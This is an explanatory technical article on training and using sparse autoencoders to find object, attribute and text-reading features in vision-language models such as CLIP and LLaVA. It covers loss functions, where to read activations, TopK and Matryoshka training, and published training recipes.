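# Sparse autoencoders for finding object, attribute and text-reading features in vision-language models

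## What a sparse autoencoder does inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. Its intermediate results are activation vectors, long lists of numbers that people cannot interpret by looking at them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each of these vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns from many example vectors. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing a person can name, such as a bus, the colour red or the printed word STOP.

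Researchers use SAEs to identify what information a model's activations contain, then change one piece of it and see whether the output changes. Most published work on images concerns two model families, CLIP and LLaVA. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a caption fits an image. LLaVA, from 2023, answers questions about an image in text. Both are small and old compared with the leading systems of 2026, so findings about them may not apply to those systems.

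### One photograph, from pixels to answer

When LLaVA-1.5, the version that most SAE studies of the LLaVA family use, is given a photograph of a red bus and the question "What colour is the bus?", the vision encoder processes the photograph first. The encoder is a transformer, a stack of similar layers, and was originally the image half of CLIP. It takes the photograph at 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 × 24 grid of square patches, giving the 576 patches that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports for this model. Each patch becomes a vector, and an extra vector, the CLS token, serves as a summary of the whole image.

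These vectors pass through 24 layers. At each position, a layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Part of every layer also moves information between positions, so in the late layers the vector at a patch on the bus's wheel can hold information about the rest of the bus or the street. A feature that fires at one patch may therefore describe something other than that patch's pixels.

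The encoder's vectors then pass through the projector, a small network that maps them into the language model's word-embedding space. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the first LLaVA, used a single matrix, H = WZ, where Z holds the encoder's patch vectors and H the vectors that the language model receives. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network for LLaVA-1.5 and reported somewhat better benchmark scores. In both models, each output vector has the same length as a word's vector. People call the vectors on both sides of the projector "visual tokens", which can be confusing because the two sets lie in different spaces, and a dictionary trained on one can't be applied directly to the other.

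The projected visual tokens then join the question's tokens in one sequence, often in the middle of the instruction, as *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) describes. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, that sequence passes through the 32 language layers of Vicuna, an open chat model, according to the breakdown in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). These layers have their own residual stream. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image, the question and whatever it has already written. It emits one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats, producing the word "red" in one of these steps.

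Higher-resolution images take more tokens. In the configuration that *Don't Ask the LLM* tests, LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA, encodes an image in up to five pieces of 576 patches each, or 2,880 visual tokens.

In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu and colleagues kept the CLIP encoder's weights fixed while training LLaVA. They first trained the projector alone, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then the projector and the language model together. The encoder in that version of LLaVA is therefore still CLIP's, and an SAE trained on CLIP alone should work there too. Pach and colleagues (2025) rely on this kind of transfer in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They train an SAE on CLIP's activations and insert it after the vision encoder in LLaVA, without changing the language model.

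### CLIP on its own

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each outputs a single vector, and the two vectors have the same number of dimensions so they can be compared. CLIP has no projector into a language model and does not generate text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million images with their accompanying text. At each step, they adjusted both encoders on a batch of N image-text pairs to raise the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lower it for the N² − N false ones. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step involved more than a billion false pairings.

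CLIP's developers first tried training the network to predict captions word by word, but it learned slowly. Matching is an easier task because the network only has to identify which text, as a whole, belongs to an image. To classify a photograph of a bus with CLIP, one encodes phrases such as "a photo of a bus" and "a photo of a tram" and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. Researchers who alter a feature inside CLIP therefore measure a change in similarity scores, whereas the same alteration in LLaVA can change the words of an answer.

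### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Examining a vision-language model one neuron at a time works only occasionally. A neuron, which is a single entry of an activation vector, is usually polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things with no evident connection. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in an older image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Pach and colleagues describe neurons in CLIP that fire for objects as different as cellphones and rulers.

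In the residual stream, there is also little reason to expect individual coordinates to line up with concepts, because nothing in the architecture makes one coordinate special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could apply an invertible linear transformation to such a space, undo it in the weights that read from the space, and get a model that behaves identically but whose coordinates are all different.

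The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference is rarely a problem if features are sparse, meaning that few are present in any one input.

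Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring points of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at 1 also shows up at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) on each neighbour. This leakage causes errors unless the network filters it out.

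That is good evidence that superposition can happen. It is less settled whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons in large models, and the same paper states that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Bricken and colleagues give a rival explanation. Suppose that a model has a single on-off neuron and that the data contain four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model gets that case right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though there is no superposition. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that features can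 also come to share a neuron by chance when training starts from random weights, even if there are more than enough neurons.

A polysemantic neuron alone is therefore weak evidence for superposition. The design of an SAE is still based on two ideas from superposition, that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some concepts have a more complicated shape than a single direction, and an ordinary SAE will probably represent these awkwardly.

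### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation vector with d entries, and let the dictionary have n features, usually many more than d. (The ratio n/d is the expansion factor.) In the form that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use for image encoders, the first layer of the SAE, its encoder, turns x into n activation values:

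$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or active by some positive amount. The second layer, the decoder, builds an approximation of x from those values:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies every direction by its feature's activation, adds them up and adds a constant vector. Training then adjusts all the weights to minimise

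$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all activations times a constant λ, which pushes most activations to zero. The goal is to keep the number of active features small (its average over tokens is called L0), but a count has no useful gradient, so training penalizes the sum instead. An SAE could halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every decoder direction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by fixing the length of each direction.

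A case in two dimensions shows what the penalty does. Take a dictionary with three decoder directions, all of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose, purely for illustration, that they stand for "wheels", "windows" and "bus". The activation to explain is (1.2, 1.6), and there are two tidy ways to write it:

- 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), with an L1 cost of 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8
- 2 × (0.6, 0.8), with an L1 cost of 2

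Both reconstructions are exact, as are infinitely many mixtures of them, so reconstruction error does not distinguish them. If the third feature has strength t, the first has strength 1.2 − 0.6t and the second 1.6 − 0.8t, for a total penalty of 2.8 − 0.4t. This penalty falls until t reaches 2, where the first two features switch off. Among exact reconstructions, the one that uses only the third feature therefore has the lowest penalty.

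To reach this solution, the encoder has to learn to keep some features at zero. If it only measured how far x points along each direction, it would get 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so all three features would fire and the reconstruction would be twice the right length. With an encoder row of (1, −0.75), for example, the "wheels" feature is 1 on the vector (1, 0) and exactly 0 on (1.2, 1.6).

The L1 penalty also makes the trained SAE understate features a little, because smaller activations lower the penalty. In the same example, with only the third feature active at strength a, the loss is (2 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 2 − λ/2 instead of 2. TopK avoids this by enforcing sparsity directly. It keeps the K largest activations, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction with no L1 term. With K = 1, "bus" is still the best choice in the example because it reconstructs the vector perfectly,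 while "wheels" alone leaves a squared error of 2.56 and "windows" alone leaves 1.44.

The SAE would use a single "bus" feature even if an earlier layer had written 1.2 of "wheels" and 1.6 of "windows" into the vector separately, because one feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. The arithmetic therefore doesn't establish that the model itself represents "bus" as a single concept.

### Whether the model uses a feature

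Two kinds of experiment address that gap. In ablation, researchers remove a feature's contribution from the activations and test what the model can no longer do. In steering, they raise or lower a feature's activation, or add its decoder direction, and measure how the output changes.

They are necessary because the loss above depends only on x and its reconstruction, not on what the model does with x afterwards. A feature may fire on every photograph of a bus even though the language layers base their answer on other directions or on the wording of the question. It may also track something that merely accompanies buses, such as asphalt. Stevens and colleagues object to an older technique that looks for directions matching human concepts, because a match between activations and a concept does not prove that the concept drives the decision. Bricken and colleagues see an advantage in leaving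 a feature's effects on the model out of the loss, since those effects can then serve as an independent check on the features.

Ablating a feature can have a quite specific effect on a model's predictions. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in a language model that fires on certain apostrophes. When they ablated it, the model's prediction of the letter "s", which usually follows an apostrophe in words like "let's", fell the most.

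### Origins

Sparse dictionary learning dates from the 1990s, and Makhzani and Frey applied a TopK-style autoencoder to images in 2013. The current line of work began with language models in 2023. That September, Cunningham and colleagues published dictionaries for two small Pythia models, and in October Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 features. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) reported dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Although the team had trained the dictionaries only on text, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge. The same year, Hugo Fry and another group independently trained dictionaries on CLIP's vision encoder. Fry used only the CLS token, the one vector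 per image that summarises the whole picture, and left the patches for later.

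## Choosing which activations to decompose

In a LLaVA-style model, researchers can read activations at five places, each suited to different questions: the encoder's CLS token, its patch tokens, the projector output, and the language layers at either image positions or text positions. A dictionary like Fry's, which covers only the CLS token, can show that a photograph contains a bus but not where the bus is.

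### The encoder's summary token and its patches

The CLS token is the natural choice for finding features that describe the whole image. CLIP computes its image vector from this token, so changing a CLS feature can directly change a similarity score. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) tested how well linear probes, which are simple classifiers, could predict an image's class from the activations of a single token. They used DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into classes, the probe on the CLS token was right 85.6% of the time, and the probe on a patch from the middle of the image was right 73.3% of the time.

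The CLS token is less useful for explaining LLaVA, because LLaVA sends only the patch vectors through the projector. A feature that exists only in the final CLS vector can't affect LLaVA's answer.

Patch tokens let researchers locate things within an image. In the method that Stevens and colleagues use, a person highlights some patches, and the SAE computes the feature activations at each one. The method then sums each feature's activations over those patches, picks the features with the largest totals and retrieves other images that activate them strongly. Stevens and colleagues also suppressed features such as "sand" at the patches, which changed the output of a segmentation head, a small network that labels each region of the image. This shows that the segmentation head uses those features. LLaVA's language layers take the same kind of vectors as input but may rely on other features, so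 researchers have to repeat the test on those layers.

### High-norm tokens

A patch token may contain little information about its own patch. Darcet and colleagues reported in 2024 that in CLIP and other large vision transformers, a few patch tokens have a much higher norm (vector length) than the rest. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary of the findings, these tokens appear mostly in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds, and they lose information about their own pixels and position but hold information about the whole image. In the DINOv2 comparison, a probe on a single high-norm token reached 84.5%, almost as high as a probe on the CLS token. A "bus" feature that fires on a patch of empty sky may therefore correctly indicate that the image contains a bus, but not where the bus is.

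Jiang and colleagues traced the long vectors to a small number of neurons. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open reproduction of CLIP, the vectors appear after layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons, which they named "register neurons", are consistently very active at those positions. When they copied each register neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else, the long vectors appeared at that patch instead. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

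They also used this trick on photographs with a misleading word written on the object. The word originally fooled CLIP in 50.5% of cases. This fell to 7.5% when they moved the high-norm tokens onto the patches with the writing, and to 7.6% when they painted over the writing instead. This is good evidence that a patch loses its local content when it becomes a high-norm token.

In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, high-norm tokens from the vision encoder also distort the language model's attention maps. Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm activations to an extra token outside the image and did not pass that token to the language model. The attention maps became cleaner, and the average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

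### Local and global features

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested how strongly CLIP's tokens and features are tied to location. They took two crops from the same image, one shifted one patch to the right and down. Where the crops overlap, the patches have identical pixels and differ only in their surroundings and their position in the grid. They then measured how far the CLS token's attention moved between the crops, using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance attention must move to turn one map into the other. In CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the version in LLaVA-1.5, attention to high-norm tokens moved by 5.2 patch widths and attention to the other tokens by 1.5.

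For individual features, Ro and colleagues define a Contextual Dependency Score (CDS). They take the five images that activate feature j most strongly, make the two crops of each and record the feature's activation at every shared patch. After scaling each map to sum to 1, they compute

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\,M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)$$

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two maps for image m, EMD is the earth mover's distance, and D is the diagonal of the shared grid. For this encoder the shared grid is 23 × 23 patches, so D is about 32.5 patch widths. A feature with a low score stays on the same content when the crop shifts. Ro and colleagues call low-scoring features local and high-scoring features global. A "dog" feature could be either, since it might respond to a patch of fur or to evidence from the whole animal.

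Most features form one large group with low scores. Ro and colleagues set the threshold at 0.13, which corresponds to an average movement of about 4.2 patch widths, and counted 22,323 local and 10,445 global features. About a third of the features in the dictionary therefore indicate location poorly. In the ordinary ViT-L/14, 15% of features were global, but they chose each model's threshold by looking at its histogram, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The global features were also often harder to label, with diffuse activations and top images that had less in common.

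Ro and colleagues subtracted either the local or the global features from the patch vectors and trained new linear probes on the remainder. In the 336-pixel encoder, removing the local features lowered the segmentation score (the overlap between predicted and true regions) from 24.9 to 15.5, while removing the global ones lowered it only to 24.0. ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.9% without the local features and to 82.1% without the global ones, so either group is enough to identify the main object. In the smaller ViT-B/16, however, removing the local features cut accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9%. Because the researchers trained a new probe after each removal, these scores measure the information left in the vectors, not which features CLIP itself relies on.

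Discarding the global features doesn't fully solve the problem in the 336-pixel encoder, because its local features are also more active on high-norm tokens. Ro and colleagues suggest that many of these local features describe plain backgrounds, where high-norm tokens tend to appear. Anyone who uses a feature's activation map as evidence of location should check the norms of the patches where it fires and repeat the one-patch shift for that feature.

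### The projector output

In LLaVA, the language model receives image information only through the projector. Examining the projector's output can therefore show whether a piece of that information reached the language model, but not whether the model uses it.

In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) trained SAEs at several places in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested them on construction scenes with a worker and an excavator. Zhou scored each feature by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (random guessing gives 0.5). The best "worker" feature at the projector reached 0.857.

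The relation between the worker and the excavator, near or far, was harder to read. Linear probes for it reached at most about 0.70 in the encoder and peaked at 0.823 in language layer 21. The language layers may make some information easier to read, but Zhou averaged over all token positions in a layer, so the gain may have come from text positions. The best single SAE feature for the relation at layer 21 scored only 0.548, so information can be present without a matching feature.

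A dictionary trained on the projector output and one trained on an early language layer should find much the same image features. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that visual tokens stay similar to their input vectors, especially until the middle layers, whereas text tokens often fall below a cosine similarity of 0.4 with theirs by layer 4. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) replaced the image vectors at a later layer with those from an earlier one and got captions with nearly the same meaning.

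### Image positions in the language layers

Although the vectors at image positions change little with depth, their influence on the output changes greatly. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) measured this in LLaVA-NeXT 7B by setting the residual stream to zero at all image positions in a chosen layer and having the model describe the image. GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of the descriptions. Zeroing in the early layers ruined them, but the effect fell steeply towards the middle of the model and was negligible after layer 12. The researchers conclude that by then the image information has moved to the text positions.

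Coherence is a weak measure of this because it reflects how well-formed a text is. To check their judge against people, Rajaram and colleagues asked people which of two answers was more grammatical. Under their scoring, a fluent description of the wrong object can get full marks for coherence, so a model that had lost the image at layer 13 could too. The collapse in the early layers is also ambiguous, since hundreds of zero vectors are unlike anything in the model's training and might disrupt it for that reason alone.

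Their steering experiment is better evidence because it scores the content of the answers. For a pair of ImageNet classes, they averaged the activations at image positions over pictures of each class and took the difference between the two averages. They added this vector at every image position in one layer and had the judge rate how far the answers moved towards the target class. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. Steering had a stronger effect in earlier layers. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other language models, with steering of selected patches working best in the first three layers of Gemma models and the first two of a LLaMA model.

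Meanwhile, linear probes on the image positions of LLaVA-NeXT could identify the ImageNet class throughout the model. A feature at an image position in a late layer may therefore be readable by a probe but unused by the model. This matters for the dictionaries Rajaram and colleagues published, because three of the five layers they used (8, 12, 16, 20 and 24) lie beyond the point where zeroing stopped affecting coherence. Their human raters also found more features with matching image and text meanings in later layers, which gives researchers a reason to study those layers.

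Layer 12 isn't a general boundary, however. In LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models, Ghosh and colleagues deleted the image tokens after a chosen layer, which avoids the zero vectors. Early deletion did fairly little harm to single-token answers. Captions came close to the intact model's only when the image tokens were kept until later layers, probably because the model uses the image again for each new word. *VisiPruner* (2025) found that discarding visual tokens from layer 26 onwards hardly changed accuracy on the image-question benchmark GQA (61.95 before, 61.91 after).

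The cut-off thus depends on the model and on the kind of answer. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its SAE at layer 21 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B, and we can't tell from LLaVA results whether that model's answers still depend on the image positions at that layer. Before training a dictionary at a late image position, it is worth deleting the image tokens from that layer on and checking whether the answers are still correct.

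### Text positions

In later layers, text positions are the better place to look for what the model has taken from the image, but the choice of text position matters. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) blocked image information from reaching text tokens, one token at a time. Blocking the final token before the answer had the largest effect. The role tokens, which mark whether the user or the model is speaking, also mattered. The words of the question ("What is the main object in the image?") received no significant image information directly. For simple questions like this one, an SAE trained only on question words would probably miss most of the image information.

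You can't tell from a feature at the final token which part of the image it came from, or even whether it came from the image. If the model is asked what color a bus is, a "red" feature there may mean only that the model is about to write "red", perhaps because red buses were common in its training text. Asking the same question about an image of a blue bus would help to show whether the feature depends on the image.

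Information in the language layers can also have little influence on the answer. Zhou asked Qwen2.5-VL whether a worker was in danger from an excavator. A probe on layer 21 distinguished near from far workers with an AUROC of 0.824, but the model's answer score reached only 0.681, and the model called 74% of the far scenes hazardous. However, Zhou had pasted the workers into these scenes. On unedited photographs, where people had judged which workers were within the excavator's reach, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.521, so the probe may have picked up something specific to the edited images.

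### Matching the question to the place

| Question | Where to read | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the encoder represent the object? | CLS token for CLIP's scores, patch tokens for LLaVA | LLaVA does not receive the CLS token |
| Where is the object? | Encoder patch tokens, using local features | High-norm tokens; repeat with a one-patch shift |
| Did the information reach the language model? | Projector output | The model may not use it |
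| Does the answer depend on it? | Image positions in early language layers, with ablation or steering | Score the answer's content, not its fluency |
| What has the model gathered for its answer? | Final token and role tokens in later language layers | The feature may reflect a guess from the wording |

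## Training a dictionary and checking its reconstruction

After choosing a layer and a set of token positions, researchers run many images and texts through the model, record the activation vectors at those positions and train an SAE to reconstruct them. The model's weights stay fixed. Three published recipes cover most of the decisions involved. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained a dictionary on one language layer of LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3-8B (*Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, 2025). Rajaram and colleagues trained five dictionaries on the language layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Pach and colleagues worked on CLIP's vision encoder (*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*).

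### Choosing data and sampling tokens

An SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for something that never appears in its training data. If the images are all photographs of animals, the dictionary will probably lack features for road signs, even if the vision-language model represents road signs well. Kissane and colleagues showed that SAE features depend heavily on the dataset. Rajaram and colleagues cited this result and chose ShareGPT4V, a varied set of 1.2 million captioned images.

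Zhang and colleagues used the roughly 779,000 samples on which LLaVA-NeXT's developers had fine-tuned the model. They kept the text and images in the same format as in fine-tuning, whereas earlier SAE work on language models had used plain pretraining text. The fine-tuning format probably suits a chat model better because the role tokens, which carry some of the image information, appear in their usual places.

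In the language layers, the training data also needs a balance of image and text vectors. LLaVA-NeXT can turn one image into 2,880 visual tokens. With a caption of 200 tokens, 94% of the vectors would come from the image, and because the loss is averaged over vectors, the SAE would use most of its features to represent images. One remedy is to sample about 200 of the visual tokens and keep the whole caption. Rajaram and colleagues, who stress this balance, draw activations at random from image and text positions and shuffle them so that each batch contains both.

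The balance between image and text tokens matters less for someone who wants only visual features, and it doesn't arise in CLIP's image encoder, which processes no text. For most of their experiments, Pach and colleagues recorded one CLS vector per ImageNet photograph. For steering LLaVA, which needs patch vectors, they took two random tokens per image. Patches from the same image resemble each other, so sampling few from each gives variety, but it can miss small things. If a street sign covers 6 of 576 patches, two random patches include part of it only about 2% of the time. A dictionary meant for small objects or written words needs more patches per image, or images in which these things are large.

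Researchers often organise the training run around storage limits. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, and their CLS vectors, with 1,024 numbers of four bytes each, take up about 5 GB, so Pach and colleagues could extract them all in advance. The 1.5 billion vectors that Rajaram and colleagues used have 4,096 numbers each and would fill about 12 TB even at two bytes per number. At that scale it is usually easier to run the model alongside the SAE and discard the vectors after use.

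### Scaling the activations

Activation vectors can have far larger norms in one layer than in another, which changes the effect of a given sparsity coefficient λ. If all vectors become ten times as long, the squared error grows a hundredfold but the L1 penalty grows only tenfold, so the same λ gives the penalty a tenth of its former weight relative to the error.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) avoid this by dividing all activations from one place by a single number, chosen so that their squared length averages 1. Their settings then carry over more reliably from layer to layer. After training, they build the scaling into the SAE's weights so that users can feed in raw activations. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a 2026 set of TopK dictionaries, instead scales activations to an average length of √d.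 Feature activations are therefore on different scales in different dictionaries, so clamping a feature to 50 may be mild in one and extreme in another.

Dividing every activation by the same number doesn't change the relative norms of tokens. If one token's activation has ten times the norm of its neighbours' and the SAE reconstructs each with the same proportional error, that token adds a hundred times as much to the squared-error loss as each neighbour does. When training on patch tokens, it is worth computing the error for high-norm tokens separately, and perhaps leaving them out.

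### Width

The dictionary of Zhang and colleagues has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers, an expansion factor of 32. The encoder needs one weight for each pair of feature and vector entry, and so does the decoder:

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 131{,}072 = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

That is about 1.07 billion weights for a single layer, roughly an eighth as many as in the language model. At four bytes each, they take up 4.3 GB. Training with Adam, the optimiser used in the other two recipes, also requires a gradient and two running averages for every weight, which brings the total to about 17 GB, not counting the model that produces the activations.

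Zhang and colleagues also tried 2¹⁸ features, which doubles all these numbers, and saw no decrease in the loss. This was a good reason to stop at 2¹⁷, but the layer may still have more features. The larger dictionary may have needed more data or longer training. A wider dictionary can also split a "bus" feature into features for several kinds of bus without reconstructing the activations much better.

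### TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka training

Let a(x) be the activation values from the SAE's encoder, before any selection. TopK then keeps only the K largest for each token:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(a(x)\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues use this form with K = 256, so at most 0.2% of the features are active on any token.

A fixed K gives a patch of blank sky as many features as a patch full of detail. BatchTopK instead shares the allowance across a batch. For a batch of B vectors, let τ be the (B × K)-th largest activation in the whole batch. Then

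$$f_i(x_b) = \begin{cases} a_i(x_b) & \text{if } a_i(x_b) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose K = 2 and a batch has two tokens, a sky patch with activations 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and a bus patch with activations 3, 2.5 and 2. TopK keeps the two largest activations from each token. BatchTopK keeps the four largest across the batch, so the bus patch gets three features and the sky patch gets one. A high-norm token tends to have large activations, so it would probably get more than K features.

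This rule makes a token's features depend on what else is in the batch, which is inconvenient for analysing a single image. After training, Pach and colleagues therefore replace it with a fixed threshold γ for each feature. They set γ by averaging the feature's smallest positive activation over several batches. The number of active features then varies. With K = 20 in training, they measured averages between 19.2 and 25.1. Taken literally, their formula for the replacement, ReLU(a − γ), also subtracts γ from every activation above the threshold. This would weaken every feature, so anyone reproducing their work should check whether the code does it.

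McDougall and colleagues learn the thresholds during training instead. Their activation function, JumpReLU, leaves an activation unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The loss penalises the number of active features directly, using an estimated gradient near the threshold.

Matryoshka training changes the reconstruction term and works with any of these activation functions. It puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the vector on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Pach and colleagues write the reconstruction loss as

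$$R(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \big\lVert x - \hat{x}^{1:m} \big\rVert_2$$

where x̂^{1:m} is the reconstruction from the first m features alone and M is the list of group sizes. For a dictionary with 65,536 features, their default sizes are 4,096, 12,288, 28,672 and 65,536. The first group contributes to all four terms, so it should learn broad features that help on many inputs, while the last features to join can specialise. This also helps against feature absorption, in which a general "bus" feature stays off for double-deckers because a narrower feature has taken them over.

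To see whether the order matches a human hierarchy, Pach and colleagues trained a dictionary on pictures of plants and animals, with groups of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features. For each feature, they took the 16 images that activated it most and measured how deep in the tree of species the images' common ancestors lay. A greater depth means a narrower feature. The average depths for the five groups were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06, so later features were mostly narrower. The first group is an exception, but its average covers only three features.

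Matryoshka training makes reconstruction somewhat worse. On CLIP's final output with K = 20, BatchTopK alone explained 70.1% of the variance at expansion factor 1, and adding the Matryoshka loss lowered this to 66.8%. At expansion factor 64, the gap was less than one percentage point.

The choice of activation function may matter less than the sparsity setting. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compared ReLU, TopK and gated SAEs on three image encoders, varying K from 4 to 256 and the expansion factor from 8 to 32. (A gated SAE uses one set of weights to decide whether a feature is on and another to set its strength.) TopK reconstructed unfamiliar images well, but classifiers trained on the three types' features performed similarly. High sparsity lowered classification accuracy for CLIP, whereas accuracy for DINOv2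 changed little across a wide range of settings.

### Dead features

Some features stop firing during training and never recover. When ReLU outputs zero, its gradient is also zero, so a feature that is off for every input gets no gradient to update it. The same happens in TopK to a feature that is never among the top K. These dead features take up memory and leave the dictionary with fewer usable features than its nominal width.

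SAEs with an explicit sparsity penalty are commonly trained by introducing the penalty gradually. At the start, the decoder directions are random and no feature helps much with reconstruction, so a full-strength penalty can permanently deactivate many features, leaving them "dead". Rajaram and colleagues raise the penalty weight λ from 0 to 5 over the first 5% of training steps. Olson and colleagues also use a 5% warm-up, to reduce dead features.

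TopK has no λ to warm up. Zhang and colleagues add an auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. It works in four steps:

1. Mark as dead every feature that hasn't fired over a long stretch of training tokens.
2. Compute the error e = x − x̂ that the active features leave behind.
3. Select the dead features with the largest encoder outputs and let them build an estimate ê of that error.
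4. Add a small multiple α of their own squared error to the loss:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

The second term gives dead features a gradient and trains them on whatever the dictionary still fails to reconstruct. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* selects 512 features in step 3 and sets α to 1/32.

A feature that never activates on a test set may be rare rather than dead. Zhang and colleagues recorded activations on 46,684 images when looking for each feature's top examples. If an object appears in one image out of 50,000, a random set of 46,684 images has a 39% chance of not containing it. One should therefore check whether a feature activates on the training data before discarding it as dead.

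### The three recipes compared

| | Zhang and colleagues | Rajaram and colleagues | Pach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3-8B | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels |
| Where | Language layer 25 | Language layers 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 | Encoder layers 11, 17, 22, 23 and the final output |
| Data | About 779,000 instruction samples | 1.2 million captioned images | ImageNet photographs |
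| Tokens | Image and text, in the fine-tuning format | Image and text, balanced | CLS; two random tokens per image for steering |
| SAE type | TopK with auxiliary loss | ReLU with L1 penalty | BatchTopK, with or without Matryoshka |
| Features | 131,072 (expansion 32) | About 32,000 (expansion 8) | Expansion 1 to 64 (1,024 to 65,536 in the encoder layers) |
| Active per token | 256 | About 5 | About 20 |
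| Weights per dictionary | 1.07 billion | 0.27 billion | 2 million to 134 million in the encoder layers |
| Length of training | Batches of 8 samples, with gradients accumulated over 4 | 1.5 billion tokens in batches of 4,096 | 100,000 steps of 4,096 vectors |

The training lengths are hard to compare because the vectors differ in variety. Pach and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps, processing about 410 million vectors, but ImageNet supplies only 1.2 million CLS vectors, so the SAE was trained on each one about 340 times. Olson and colleagues made only three passes over the same kind of data.

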